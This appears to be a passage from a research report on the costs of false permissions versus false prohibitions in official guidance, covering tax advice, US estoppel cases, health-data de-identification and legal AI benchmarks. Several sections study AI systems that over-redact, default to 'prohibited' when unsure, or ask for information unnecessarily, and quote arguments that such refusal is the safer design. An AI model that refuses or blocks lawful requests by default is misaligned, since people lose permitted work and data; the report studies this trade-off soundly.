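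The format of the guidance also affected what people concluded. In one scenario, a man with breathing difficulties left a smoke-filled city on his doctor's advice and wanted to deduct the cost of the trip. The law on this is unsettled. Of those who read the publication, 77% concluded that he could not deduct it, compared with 53% of those who went through the tool's questions. Cauble doesn't argue that such guidance does more harm than good, since many people might do worse without it.

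### What each error leads to in tax law

A taxpayer who follows a false permission pays too little tax. If an audit uncovers the error, the taxpayer owes the missing tax, interest and possibly a penalty. Someone who asked only when filling in the return owed the tax anyway, so the error adds just the interest, any penalty and the difficulty of finding money that may already be spent. Someone who asked before making a decision can lose much more. The graduate, for example, might have enrolled only because a deduction would make the degree affordable.

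A taxpayer can escape some penalties by showing "reasonable cause" and "good faith". Relying on official guidance helps but isn't enough by itself. In *Sadberry v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court rejected this defence from a man who said he had relied on the instructions for a tax form. He was an attorney, and the court thought he should have sought professional advice. Even when the defence succeeds, it removes only the penalty, and the taxpayer still owes the tax and interest.

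Automatic relief from penalties is narrower still, covering only wrong written advice that the IRS gave in reply to a specific written request. According to Cauble's *Disclaimers*, the Interactive Tax Assistant displays a notice that its answers are not advice of that kind. But the notice refers to "section 6404(f)" of the tax code without explaining what the section does.

IRS staff have used an automated tool to decide whether a taxpayer had reasonable cause. Olson's *Reflections on Automated Agencies* cites a 2010 IRS study in which users of that tool reached the wrong decision in 55% of cases while believing they were right in all of them. From 2001 to 2019, Olson was the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS.

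None of these defences helps after a false prohibition, because someone who paid too much has no penalty to remove. The taxpayer can amend the return if they discover the error in time, but relying on official advice doesn't extend the deadline. In *Tallon v. United States* (1984), a federal court refused extra time to a taxpayer who had relied on an IRS agent's incorrect statement. In Cauble's survey, however, 56% of respondents in one scenario and 52% in another thought that the taxpayer would get more time. In the two scenarios about guidance that was too favourable, 41% and 48% thought that the taxpayer would face no penalty.

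### Why official advice seldom binds the government

A private company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes. Offenhartz reports that a court ordered Air Canada to refund a customer after the airline's chatbot misstated its refund policy. People who rely on wrong government advice sometimes invoke **estoppel**, a doctrine that stops a party from going back on a statement after someone has relied on it. This argument rarely works against the US government.

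The U.S. Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned a false permission from a human adviser. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned too much, so before taking on overtime he asked a Navy personnel office about the limit. A specialist there described an old rule, under which a single year above the limit did not matter, and gave him an outdated official form with the same rule. Congress had changed the rule in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of pension payments, worth $3,993.

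The U.S. Supreme Court refused to order payment, even assuming that fairness favored him. The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when a statute authorizes them, so an official's mistake cannot entitle anyone to money that Congress has withheld. The Court also feared that a different rule would bring endless lawsuits and lead agencies to give the public less free information. It left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in other kinds of cases.

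Richmond lost $3,993 in pension payments but still came out ahead in cash. He had averaged $12,494 a year from the bus job between 1982 and 1985, and in 1986 he earned about $7,400 more than that. The lost pension offset a little over half of the increase, so he worked the extra hours for less than half of what he expected.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) dealt with a false prohibition. In June 1974, Hansen asked a Social Security official whether she qualified for "mother's insurance benefits", paid to some women after a husband or former husband died. The official wrongly told her that she didn't, and she left without applying. She learned of the mistake in May 1975 and then applied. The law allowed back payments for only the 12 months before a written application, so the wrong answer cost her roughly a year of benefits, which the Court refused to restore.

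The agency's manual told officials to recommend a written application to anyone unsure of their eligibility. A low permission threshold would produce the same advice, which would have protected Hansen from the official's mistake. The official didn't follow the manual, and the Court held that it had no legal force.

The justices disagreed about how easily Hansen could have undone the harm. The majority thought the official had not caused her to do, or fail to do, anything she "could not correct at any time". Justice Marshall answered in dissent that people who don't know the law naturally give great weight to an official's advice. Marshall had the better argument, because Hansen could have applied on any day of that year, but the official's advice left her with no reason to.

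### Is a false permission always worse?

The MyCity errors support the view that a false permission is worse than a false prohibition when a third party bears the harm. If an employer is wrongly told it can fire a worker for complaining about harassment, and does so, the worker loses her job. For taxpayers asking about their own returns, a false prohibition is often worse.

Suppose $1,000 of tax depends on the answer and the IRS audits 1% of returns. After a false prohibition, the taxpayer overpays by $1,000 and may never find out. After a false permission, the taxpayer has a 99% chance of keeping $1,000 owed to the Treasury and a 1% chance of paying it late, with interest and a 20% penalty of $200. Most taxpayers would prefer the false permission, but the Treasury would prefer the false prohibition because it brings in money the Treasury isn't owed. A tax agency that weighed the two errors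 to protect its own revenue would therefore accept too many false prohibitions.

Some taxpayers are more likely to be audited than others. Cauble cites an estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. For the 2017 tax year, the IRS audited 1% of returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, compared with 0.3% of other returns. So when guidance wrongly tells people they can claim a tax benefit, those in groups audited more often are more likely to end up owing money, while others are more likely to keep a benefit they weren't entitled to.

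False prohibitions harm people without advisers most. A well-advised taxpayer is more likely to learn that their case is an exception, while others may take the tool's answer as final. But advisers can pass on the same simplifications. When Cauble surveyed 143 professional tax preparers, about 82% said they typically used IRS publications along with other sources, and another 4% relied on the publications alone.

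These errors are also hard to discover. Olson describes one that was noticed because it affected so many people at once. In 2002 the IRS decided, without announcing it, to apply an old common-law rule under which people reach a new age on the day before their birthday. The rule made children born on 1 January a year older on the last day of the tax year, so during the next filing season tax software rejected some of their parents' claims. Complaints arrived quickly, but the error had already affected more than 40,000 returns. Olson believes that many other errors in automated systems never get fixed because each harms only a few people.

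Nobody can check that belief against court records, because people sue only over errors they have discovered. Hansen's case exists because she eventually learned that she was eligible. An audit can expose a deduction someone wrongly claimed, but not one they wrongly gave up, because it doesn't appear on the return. Routine accuracy checks don't help either. Cauble reports that the IRS telephone helpline answered between 90% and 96% of tax-law questions correctly in the years with published figures between 2008 and 2019, but those percentages count both kinds of error together.

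## Declaring data de-identified

The hospital group that published patient data after a wrong "yes" cannot undo the mistake, because other people already hold copies, whereas a taxpayer who follows wrong advice can usually fix it by paying. This makes "is this dataset de-identified?" a strong candidate for a high permission threshold. Researchers have measured de-identification in detail, but mostly in a narrower sense than the group wanted to know about.

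### What the declaration does

The purpose of de-identifying data is more legal than technical, as Rijo points out in *Explaining de-identification* (2026). An organisation that holds data about identifiable people needs a lawful reason to use it, must protect it, and can share it only on certain conditions. Calling the data de-identified (the usual US term) or anonymous (the European one) removes most of those duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). A wrong declaration therefore makes every later use of the data look permitted when it may not be, including uses by people who never saw the original question.

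Removing names is rarely enough to de-identify data. In September 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the health-data company IQVIA Solutions Italy €7 million for unlawfully processing patients' data. Rock Consultancy's *Italian Regulator Fines IQVIA €7 Million* (2026) concludes that data protection law still applies in full if someone can single out a person in the data.

Fining the company does not make the patients anonymous again. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of releasing data by how much control the owner keeps. An owner can shut down a service that answers queries about the data, but cannot withdraw a file of records once somebody has copied it. AOL had this problem in 2006, when it released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users with codes in place of their user names. Journalists identified one woman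 from her searches.

### A list in the United States, an open test in Europe

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, offers two ways to de-identify data. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full postcodes and every part of a date except the year, and must not know of a way to identify someone from what remains. The research group's file fails because it contains exact admission dates and small-town postcodes. Under the second, called expert determination, a qualified expert concludes and documents that the risk of identification is very small. A file that fails Safe Harbor can still qualify this way, so an assistant that says "no, it contains dates" and stops there may be giving a false prohibition.

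Even the list is open to interpretation, because its last item is a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, read it as covering hospital abbreviations and building names. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, write that Safe Harbor does not require the removal of a hospital's name. Rorris and colleagues have a point on a literal reading, since hospital names are not among the named categories. But Palacios and colleagues are right that a hospital's name can help identify patients. They cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that had no patient names or addresses but showed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

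Under the GDPR, information is anonymous if nobody can identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", which depends on the available technology and on the time and money an attempt would take. There is no list of identifiers to remove. Baroud, Otto and colleagues (2026) complain in *MultiGraSCCo* that the regulation leaves data holders unsure when they have done enough.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had passed comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with names replaced by codes. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. According to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the Court confirmed that such coded data is not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient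 cannot realistically identify anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient, even though it remains personal data for the sender.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, built on that judgment in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines require the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant in reality", though not zero. Brännvall and colleagues explain that it must be insignificant for every person in the dataset, and that an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one. Data can also lose its anonymous status later, as attackers' methods improve and more outside information becomes available.

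Data holders can make the assessment in either of two ways. The contextual approach considers what each recipient could actually do, but it may overlook something. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients and so overestimates the danger. This may be more cautious than necessary, but the EDPB accepts it because it ensures that the data meets the legal standard in cases of doubt. The simplified approach therefore leads to more false prohibitions but fewer false permissions.

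The EDPB adopted the current version of the guidelines on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, but it had not published a final version by early December. The final version will replace an opinion from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). An assistant overstates the rule about a single successful attack if it presents the rule as settled law.

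### Cleaning text and judging a dataset

A tool that cleans clinical notes classifies each word or number as identifying or not. Declaring the data de-identified requires a single judgment about everything that remains, and that judgment depends on who will receive the data and what else they can find out. Almost all studies measure the cleaning rather than this judgment.

No study appears to give an AI system whole datasets, ask whether each is de-identified, and score the answers. Privacy-law benchmarks score verdicts, but on short descriptions of cases. A test using whole datasets would be hard to build because someone would first have to establish the right answer for each one. The nearest substitute is to try to re-identify real people in a finished dataset, which tests the judgment of whoever declared it de-identified.

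### How many identifiers the tools find

Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. With a prompt that listed HIPAA's 18 categories, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed 96.0% of the identifiers (recall), and 88.3% of its removals were correct (precision). Of two purpose-built systems, Stanford's TiDE found 75.9% and the other found 80.1%. The comparison puts TiDE at a disadvantage because it normally uses a list of each patient's details and was tested without one.

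Some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct removals. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all 49 were genuine identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then re-annotated the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which raised the count in those notes from 1,531 identifiers to 1,758. An incomplete answer key makes precision look too low. It can also make recall look too high, because it omits identifiers that the model also missed.

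Changing the prompt traded precision against recall. When Palacios and colleagues named the hospital's own kinds of identifier in the prompt, such as its abbreviations and pager numbers, Sonnet's average recall over five runs rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. Adding examples of text to leave alone raised precision to 82.9% but lowered recall by 0.6 points.

The trade-off is steeper in Burkin's *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026). Burkin built a toolkit with several settings and tested it on nursing notes containing 889 identifiers. The recall-first setting removes anything flagged by pattern rules, a model trained on clinical notes or a general language model. It missed 10 identifiers, but only about 54% of its removals were correct. The precision-first setting, which leaves out the clinical model, missed about 31,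 and 83.2% of its removals were correct.

By a rough calculation from those figures, the recall-first setting made about 570 more wrong removals to catch 21 more identifiers, or about 27 for each extra identifier. A hospital that prefers this setting treats a missed identifier as at least 27 times as bad as a needless removal. That weighting is easy to defend for a patient's surname but harder for the name of a large city.

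Burkin also tried having the language model check its own findings. Although instructed to keep a redaction when unsure, the model rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers, and precision rose by only 3.3 points. A developer who adds a self-check to reduce over-redaction could easily leave many more identifiers in the data.

### Why a high removal rate cannot clear a dataset

Rorris and colleagues tested a tool that removes identifiers from Greek hospital notes and runs entirely on a local computer. They used 500 discharge notes about fictional patients, which a language model had written in the format of real notes, and two clinicians checked every identifier. The tool removed 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers (96.59%), but 210 notes (42%) still contained at least one.

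The two figures are consistent because each note had about 16 identifiers. If a tool has a 96.59% chance of removing each one, its chance of removing all 16 is only about 58%. The chance of missing at least one is higher for longer records and larger datasets. To have a 95% chance of removing every identifier from all 500 notes, the tool could miss only about one identifier in 155,000. A vendor's claim of "over 96% removed" is therefore little help in deciding whether a hospital may declare its dataset de-identified.

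But most of the 271 leftover items did not point to a patient. In all, 199 concerned an institution, mainly the hospital's name or address in the letterhead, and most of the others were partial dates, such as the month and year of an earlier event. No patient's full name, date of birth, telephone number or social security number remained. The table shows how the results depend on which items are counted. Its last two columns assume that notes fail independently.

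| What remained in the note | Share of notes | Chance that 10 notes are all free of it | Chance that 100 notes are all free of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any identifier | 42.0% | 0.4% | Almost zero |
| Something identifying the institution | 36.0% | 1% | Almost zero |
| Something linked to the patient, even a fragment | 10.4% | 33% | Below 0.01% |
| A complete value linked to the patient, such as a relative's telephone number | 0.6% | 94% | 55% |

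The independence assumption is weakest for the institutional leftovers, because a tool that misses a hospital's letterhead once will probably miss it on every note from that hospital. The hospital can also fix that error for all its notes at once. The patient-linked fragments are more worrying because, even if Rorris and colleagues are right that Safe Harbor allows hospital names, it generally doesn't allow a month and year from the patient's history or a street from the home address.

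A final automatic check gave little protection. It scanned the cleaned text for anything formatted like an identifier and caught both leaked telephone numbers, but nothing else among the 271 items. This kind of check misses hospital names because they have no distinctive format.

A high removal rate (recall) can also be misleading, even when it is perfect. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that recall gives every identifier the same weight. A tool can score well by removing every mention of a patient's sex while missing a few dates of birth, which do far more to identify the patient. A tool that removes everything on its list may still leave an unusual job or family history that identifies the patient.

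### Attacks on text that tools have already cleaned

Krčo and colleagues measured that remaining risk. They generated texts about synthetic people with realistic US demographics, cleaned the texts with 12 tools, and had a language model infer personal details from the cleaned texts. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the country would probably share them. The risk was 44% when the original text gave identifiers in their standard form and 69% when it gave them in unusual forms. These rates would overstate the risk for an average document, because they chose people whose details made them easy to identify.

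Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested ways of anonymizing real people's interviews against AI agents that could search the web. From 1,250 published interviews about how people use AI, they found 53 in which an agent could name the interviewee or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They anonymized those 53 in different ways and attacked them again with three models. The agents still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 after standard redaction of names, dates and similar items, and 10 to 12 after an earlier method that uses a language model to rewrite revealing passages. With Li and colleagues' own method, they identified 0 to 7.

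The 26 to 40 successes are 49% to 75% of the interviews that Li and colleagues attacked, but only 2% to 3% of the original 1,250. The lower percentages matter more to a hospital estimating how many people a planned release would put at risk. But even 2% is far too high for a declaration under the EDPB's draft.

Clinical text may be safer. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports on a study that measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same clinical documents. The study combined many detectors, and Maier concludes that replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe" with enough detectors. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, because people describe their careers online, where an agent can find them, but few publish their discharge letters.

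The test that comes closest to checking a declaration about a whole dataset concerns Google searches. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and in July 2026 the European Commission specified how. Among other steps, Alphabet must remove user identifiers, shorten each search's timestamp to the day, and drop searches containing a name or other term that too few people have looked up. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment and may not try to identify anyone.

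d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, tried to identify people in a sample of this data. They chose 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences, built profiles of them from public sources, and looked for their searches. Google staff checked the suspected matches. The team correctly found 0.094% of its targets, or about 93 people, with an average of three hours' work and €105 for each. It had set a limit of 0.47% in advance, based on the strictest published standards and on the safeguards that bind recipients, and so judged the risk of identification insignificant.

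That conclusion rests on an average, and d'Entremont and colleagues acknowledge that an insignificant average risk can hide individuals who are much easier to find. The EDPB's draft requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone. The 93 successful attacks would defeat the claim of anonymity if one were always enough, but hardly any large dataset could meet that standard, and the draft also says that the risk need not be zero. The final guidelines would be more useful if they explained how to weigh a few successes among many attempts.

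The attack also tested only part of the declaration, because it depended on software first removing most direct identifiers from the search text. D'Entremont and colleagues calculated that the software would need to find at least 88% of them, and preferably 97.6%. Here a removal rate helps to justify the declaration, but only together with the attack and the controls on recipients. The Commission's measures are also meant to protect only the people who typed the searches, so someone named in a neighbour's search about an illness may still be identifiable. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, had warned the Commission in May that its proposed measures might not be enough for anonymisation in other settings.

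Who runs the attack also matters. Alphabet reported that its own testers, working against an earlier version of the measures, had identified several people in under two hours. The Commission replied that those tests were unrealistic. Alphabet has a commercial reason to find the data too dangerous to share with competitors, and the Commission has a reason to find it safe because it wants more competition.

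Brännvall and colleagues add that an attack may fail simply because it was weak. They want researchers to validate re-identification tests as laboratories validate medical ones, by trying them on data where the right answer is known and reporting the smallest leak they can detect. Without this validation, an attack that identifies nobody is poor support for declaring the data de-identified.

### What too much caution costs

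People who build de-identification tools usually treat a missed identifier as the serious error and a needless removal as a nuisance. Palacios and colleagues, for example, describe recall as their primary safety measure. But a needless removal can delete clinical information, such as a diagnosis. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that used language models for de-identification and found only one that measured how much clinical information remained.

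They then compared several tools on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists. ClinicalBERT, a model trained on medical text, wrongly removed 27,397 words or word fragments, about 19% of everything that should have stayed. Llama 3.3, a general language model from Meta, wrongly removed 2,404, or under 2%. Llama also missed 66 identifiers, while ClinicalBERT missed 474, so switching to Llama would reduce both kinds of error. But ClinicalBERT made fewer errors of both kinds on a public collection of US hospital notes, which it had been trained on. A hospital therefore needs to test a tool on its own notes before deciding how cautious to make it.

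Counting words still understates the harm when the lost words are important. Rorris and colleagues checked 6,747 pieces of clinical content and found that their tool had altered 2.82% of them. Three-quarters of the alterations affected drug names and medical terms named after people, because both look like personal names. The tool replaces each name with an invented one without marking the change, so a drug name can become a fictional person's name. A researcher studying side effects could lose the relevant cases without noticing. Li and colleagues' safer rewriting also lost roughly a quarter of the information they had set out to preserve.

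The greatest loss may come from data that nobody releases, though no one has counted the studies this has prevented. Baroud and colleagues write that accessible clinical data is scarce because hospitals and other data sources prefer to err on the side of caution. They partly blame unclear rules, which make data holders afraid of breaking the law.

This caution also slows the development of better privacy tools. Baroud and colleagues note comparatively little work on de-identification in languages other than English, because developers need real notes with the identifiers marked, which are hard to get. Rorris and colleagues had to use invented notes for the same reason. An overcautious hospital that withholds its notes can therefore make it harder for every hospital to share data safely later.

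### Answers between yes and no

A hospital can let approved researchers analyse a file in the kind of secure environment that Brännvall and colleagues describe, instead of publishing the file or withholding it. The data stays inside the environment, and the operator logs what the researchers do and reviews every result before it leaves. The data may then be anonymous for those researchers, although the same file would not be anonymous on a public website.

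Such controls also lower the threshold for permission. If they cut the harm from a wrong "yes" by three quarters, a 20:1 ratio of that harm to the harm from a wrong "no" falls to 5:1, and the probability of lawfulness needed for a "yes" falls from 95.2% to 83.3%. The probability of lawfulness will often be higher too, because fewer people can reach the data and they have fewer means of identifying anyone.

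An assistant that sees only the file does not have enough information to judge it under European law. It should ask who will receive the data, what other information they hold, and whether they can pass it on. It can tell the research group straight away that the file does not qualify under Safe Harbor in its present form. It can also explain that the group could fix this by keeping only the year of each admission and shortening or removing the postcodes, and that an expert might approve a version with more detail.

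## Legal and compliance benchmarks that show the direction of errors

Most tests of de-identification tools count missed identifiers. Legal benchmarks are closer than these tests to regulatory guidance, because models must state what a contract requires or whether an act complies with a rule. Many legal benchmarks report only accuracy, but several recent ones give enough detail to work out which way models err.

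### Invented and dropped conditions

*LegalHalluLens* tests whether models can find and copy clauses in contracts. It uses 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause, such as liability caps and non-compete terms. For each type, a model had to copy the clause or report that the contract had none. Four models each processed the contracts three times, giving 249,252 answers. A fifth model compared the clauses they found with the experts' versions and classified any difference.

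Two of its categories have a direction. A "missing condition" is a qualifier in the contract that the model left out, and an "extra condition" is one that the model added. The **Risk Direction Index (RDI)** subtracts one from the other:

RDI = (p_extra − p_missing) / 100

Here p_extra and p_missing are the percentages of a model's wrong clauses that fall into each category. A positive index means the model invents conditions more often than it drops them.

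| Model | Share of found clauses that were wrong | RDI | Absent clauses invented | Present clauses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | +0.161 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | −0.024 | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | −0.190 | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1% | −0.202 | 13.4% | 10.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 had almost the same error rate, but GPT-5.2 more often added conditions and Qwen3 more often dropped them. GPT-5.2 added a condition in 21.0% of its wrong clauses and dropped a condition in about 5%, while Qwen3 added a condition in about 3.5% of its wrong clauses and dropped a condition in 23.7%. As a share of all the clauses each model found, GPT-5.2 added conditions to about 11% and Qwen3 dropped them from about 12%.

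The index leaves out most errors, because 62% to 71% of the wrong clauses had a mistake about scope, a category with no direction. It is also a difference, so a model that invents conditions as often as it drops them scores zero, even if it does both often. The error rates are high partly because a single wrong date or missing exception made a whole clause count as wrong.

The index does not count clauses that a model invents or misses entirely, and these errors can skew in a different direction. Gemini 3 Flash invented whole clauses more often than the other models, though its index is close to zero. GPT-5.2 tended to invent conditions, but it invented and missed whole clauses at almost the same rate. Llama was the most accurate of the four at deciding whether a clause was present (89.0%), but it missed 52.8% of the clauses that set amounts or limits, such as liability caps.

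### What an omission does to a rule

*LegalHalluLens* describes dropping conditions as understating, and recommends a positive or near-zero index where a missed obligation creates liability. But both omissions and inventions can produce false permissions or false prohibitions, depending on what the model drops or adds.

Suppose a contract forbids a supplier from selling to the buyer's competitors unless the buyer agrees. If the model drops the exception, the ban looks absolute, and a supplier that already has the buyer's agreement receives a false prohibition. The table shows the result for someone whose case depends on the part in question.

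| Part of the rule | If the model drops it | If the model invents it |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to a ban ("unless the buyer agrees") | False prohibition | False permission |
| Condition on a permission ("if the licensor approves") | False permission | False prohibition |
| Trigger for a duty ("if the goods are defective") | False prohibition | False permission |
| A whole ban or duty | False permission | False prohibition |

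In the two examples in *LegalHalluLens*, the omission makes the contract look stricter and the invention makes it look safer, contrary to the simple reading. The omission drops the 50-mile limit from a non-compete clause. This makes the ban look wider than it is, so a former employee might turn down a job 80 miles away that the contract allows. The invention is a liability cap, which could lead a company to underestimate what it may have to pay.

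*LegalHalluLens* gives a better argument for preferring inventions to omissions. Reviewers can see an added condition and reject it, but they have to go back to the full clause to notice a missing one. This is true whether the invention makes the answer more permissive or more restrictive. To measure permissiveness, the fifth model would have to record whether each wrong version allows the person asking more or less than the contract does. People would also need to check its classifications, which nobody did here.

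### Requiring more evidence for one answer

Developers can make a system require stronger evidence for one answer than for the other. *LegalHalluLens* does this with a debate in which one model plays several roles. A Skeptic challenges each extracted clause, a Supporter defends it with quotations from the contract, and a Verifier searches the contract independently. If the Skeptic finds that the model copied the wrong clause, the system extracts it again. An Arbiter steps in if the debaters still disagree after two rounds, and a Judge makes the final decision.

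The Judge's rules, which the paper calls gates, are stricter for adding a clause than for deleting one. To add a clause that the first reading missed, the Judge needs the Verifier to confirm it and the debaters to agree. It may delete a clause unless the Verifier confirms that the clause is there.

The debate cut invented clauses from 524 to 287 in a test of Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, on 120 contracts. The model invented 8.4% of absent clauses, down from 15.4%, and missed 14.4% of present clauses, down from 15.8%. Because both rates fell, the debate made the model better at telling present clauses from absent ones, not just more reluctant to report a clause. The number of errors in the content of present clauses barely changed, from 642 to 641.

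The unequal gates may explain little of this result. The Skeptic and the Supporter agreed on 99.94% of clauses, so requiring their agreement can have blocked very few additions. *LegalHalluLens* also didn't test a version with equal gates. It made additions harder because, on the most error-prone types of clause, models had invented clauses more often than they missed them. But a more frequent error isn't necessarily more harmful. If overlooking a single duty could ruin a firm, its system should add clauses more readily than it deletes them.

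Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLens*, start from cost instead. They argue that wrongly permitting a violation does far more damage than wrongly flagging lawful conduct, so their system answers "prohibited" when it cannot confirm a ground for permission. For the GDPR it works in five steps:

1. Li and colleagues sort the regulation into four layers: whether it applies at all, special conditions (such as those for children or health data), ordinary provisions, and general principles.
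2. A language model reads a description of a case and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each provision, without giving an overall verdict.
3. Fixed rules combine the answers, with special conditions overriding ordinary provisions and ordinary provisions overriding general principles.
4. If the answers confirm no ground for permission, the verdict is "prohibited".
5. The system lists the provisions marked "not sure" as missing facts.

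Li and colleagues add that a human should review any "prohibited" verdict that results from uncertainty. That review would make the verdict a deferral, but their tests score it as a final answer.

For the EU AI Act, the model answers multiple-choice questions from an online compliance checker. A fixed decision graph then turns its answers into a verdict of permitted, prohibited or not applicable.

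### Accuracy gained on one law and lost on another

The table compares the accuracy of five of the eight models when they gave a verdict directly and when they used ContextLens. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, so the changes in accuracy between the two methods are more informative than the scores.

| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
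| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.67% | 86.60% | 86.88% | 88.85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.16% | 88.11% | 92.19% | 91.87% |
| GPT-5 | 74.83% | 86.33% | 87.57% | 81.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.00% | 89.16% | 92.03% | 83.12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.00% | 86.31% | 90.44% | 80.89% |

All eight models improved on the AI Act cases. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost 3 to 10 points on the GDPR cases.

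The GDPR scores look better than they are because 478 of the 628 cases have the label "prohibited". A system that always gave that answer would score 76%, and DeepSeek-R1 with ContextLens scored less than five points above that. The AI Act cases divide almost evenly among the three verdicts, so gains on them are more meaningful, since no constant answer would score much above 35%.

The default to "prohibited" explains only part of the GDPR losses. For DeepSeek-R1, just 26 cases had no confirmed ground either way, and comparing its accuracy with and without them shows that the default was wrong in 19 and right in 7. The model's total errors rose from 60 to 120, so the default accounts for at most about a third of the increase.

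Because 19 of those 26 cases were lawful, defaulting to "prohibited" was the better choice only if a false permission does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false prohibition. A hospital publishing patient data would probably judge false permissions to be that much worse, but a company asking whether it may send customers a routine notice might not.

Li and colleagues don't report separate rates for false prohibitions and false permissions, but both can be calculated from their published scores if the system's only verdicts were "permitted" and "prohibited". With ContextLens, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly prohibited about 53 of the 150 permitted cases (35%) and wrongly permitted about 67 of the 478 prohibited ones (14%). It made only 60 errors in total when it answered directly, so its false permissions must have increased. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 50 errors in total when it answered directly,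 but about 52 false prohibitions and 54 false permissions with ContextLens. The procedure was meant to prevent false permissions, but it produced more of both errors because these models became worse at telling lawful cases from unlawful ones.

In one case, a doctor's website collected personal data without a privacy policy, and the right answer was "prohibited". DeepSeek-R1's answer was that a contract with the patient could justify the processing, and the fixed rules turned this into "permitted", even though its reasoning included the fact that the website was still failing to inform its users. The default can't prevent this kind of error because it applies only when the model finds no ground for permission.

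Prohibited cases may also be much rarer in real use than in the test. If 900 of 1,000 questions concerned lawful acts and DeepSeek-R1 kept the same error rates, it would make about 318 false prohibitions and 14 false permissions. Its accuracy would fall to about 67%.

### Verdicts without the necessary facts

Another of the GDPR cases concerns a change to Microsoft's privacy policy. Microsoft told users by email and on its website, and according to the description, the change clarified existing practices without reducing anyone's rights. The answer in the key is "permitted".

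The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data only if at least one of several legal grounds applies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went through them in turn. It answered "no" for consent, because informing users is not the same as getting their agreement. It answered "not sure" for contract, because it is unclear from the description whether Microsoft needs the data to provide its service, and "no" for legal obligation. It confirmed none of the remaining grounds either, so the verdict was "prohibited".

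Li and colleagues count this as an error but then say that the case may be prohibited after all. The description supports neither verdict. The lack of consent doesn't matter if another legal ground applies, and the description covers only the notice to users, not what Microsoft does with their data. A useful answer would separate the notice from the data processing and ask which ground Microsoft relies on for the processing. A company told only "prohibited" might leave an unclear policy as it was.

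Missing facts are normal in these tests. The three models Li and colleagues examined found gaps in at least 98% of cases, with about five to seven missing facts per case. Reviewers with legal training almost always agreed that the facts were missing, but the models often disagreed about what was missing from the GDPR cases. Since a system can't defer over every gap, it has to work out which missing facts could change the verdict.

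In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote two consultations for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one with all the important facts and one without a fact that the court's decision depended on. Models had to predict the court's verdict if they had enough information and ask a question if they didn't.

Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, asked for more information in 38.7% of the complete consultations and gave a premature verdict in 16.4% of the incomplete ones. Nine of the ten models asked unnecessarily more often than they gave a premature verdict. The exception was LawLLM-7B, a small legal model, which gave a premature verdict in 67.8% of the incomplete consultations.

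Zhang and colleagues consider over-asking the safer error, because a premature verdict can mislead someone. The models probably leaned towards asking in large part because the prompt told them to ask when an important fact was missing. In a preliminary study without that prompt, three slightly older models predicted a verdict outright in 34% to 41% of their responses to incomplete consultations, and described the information as inadequate in only 4% to 7%.

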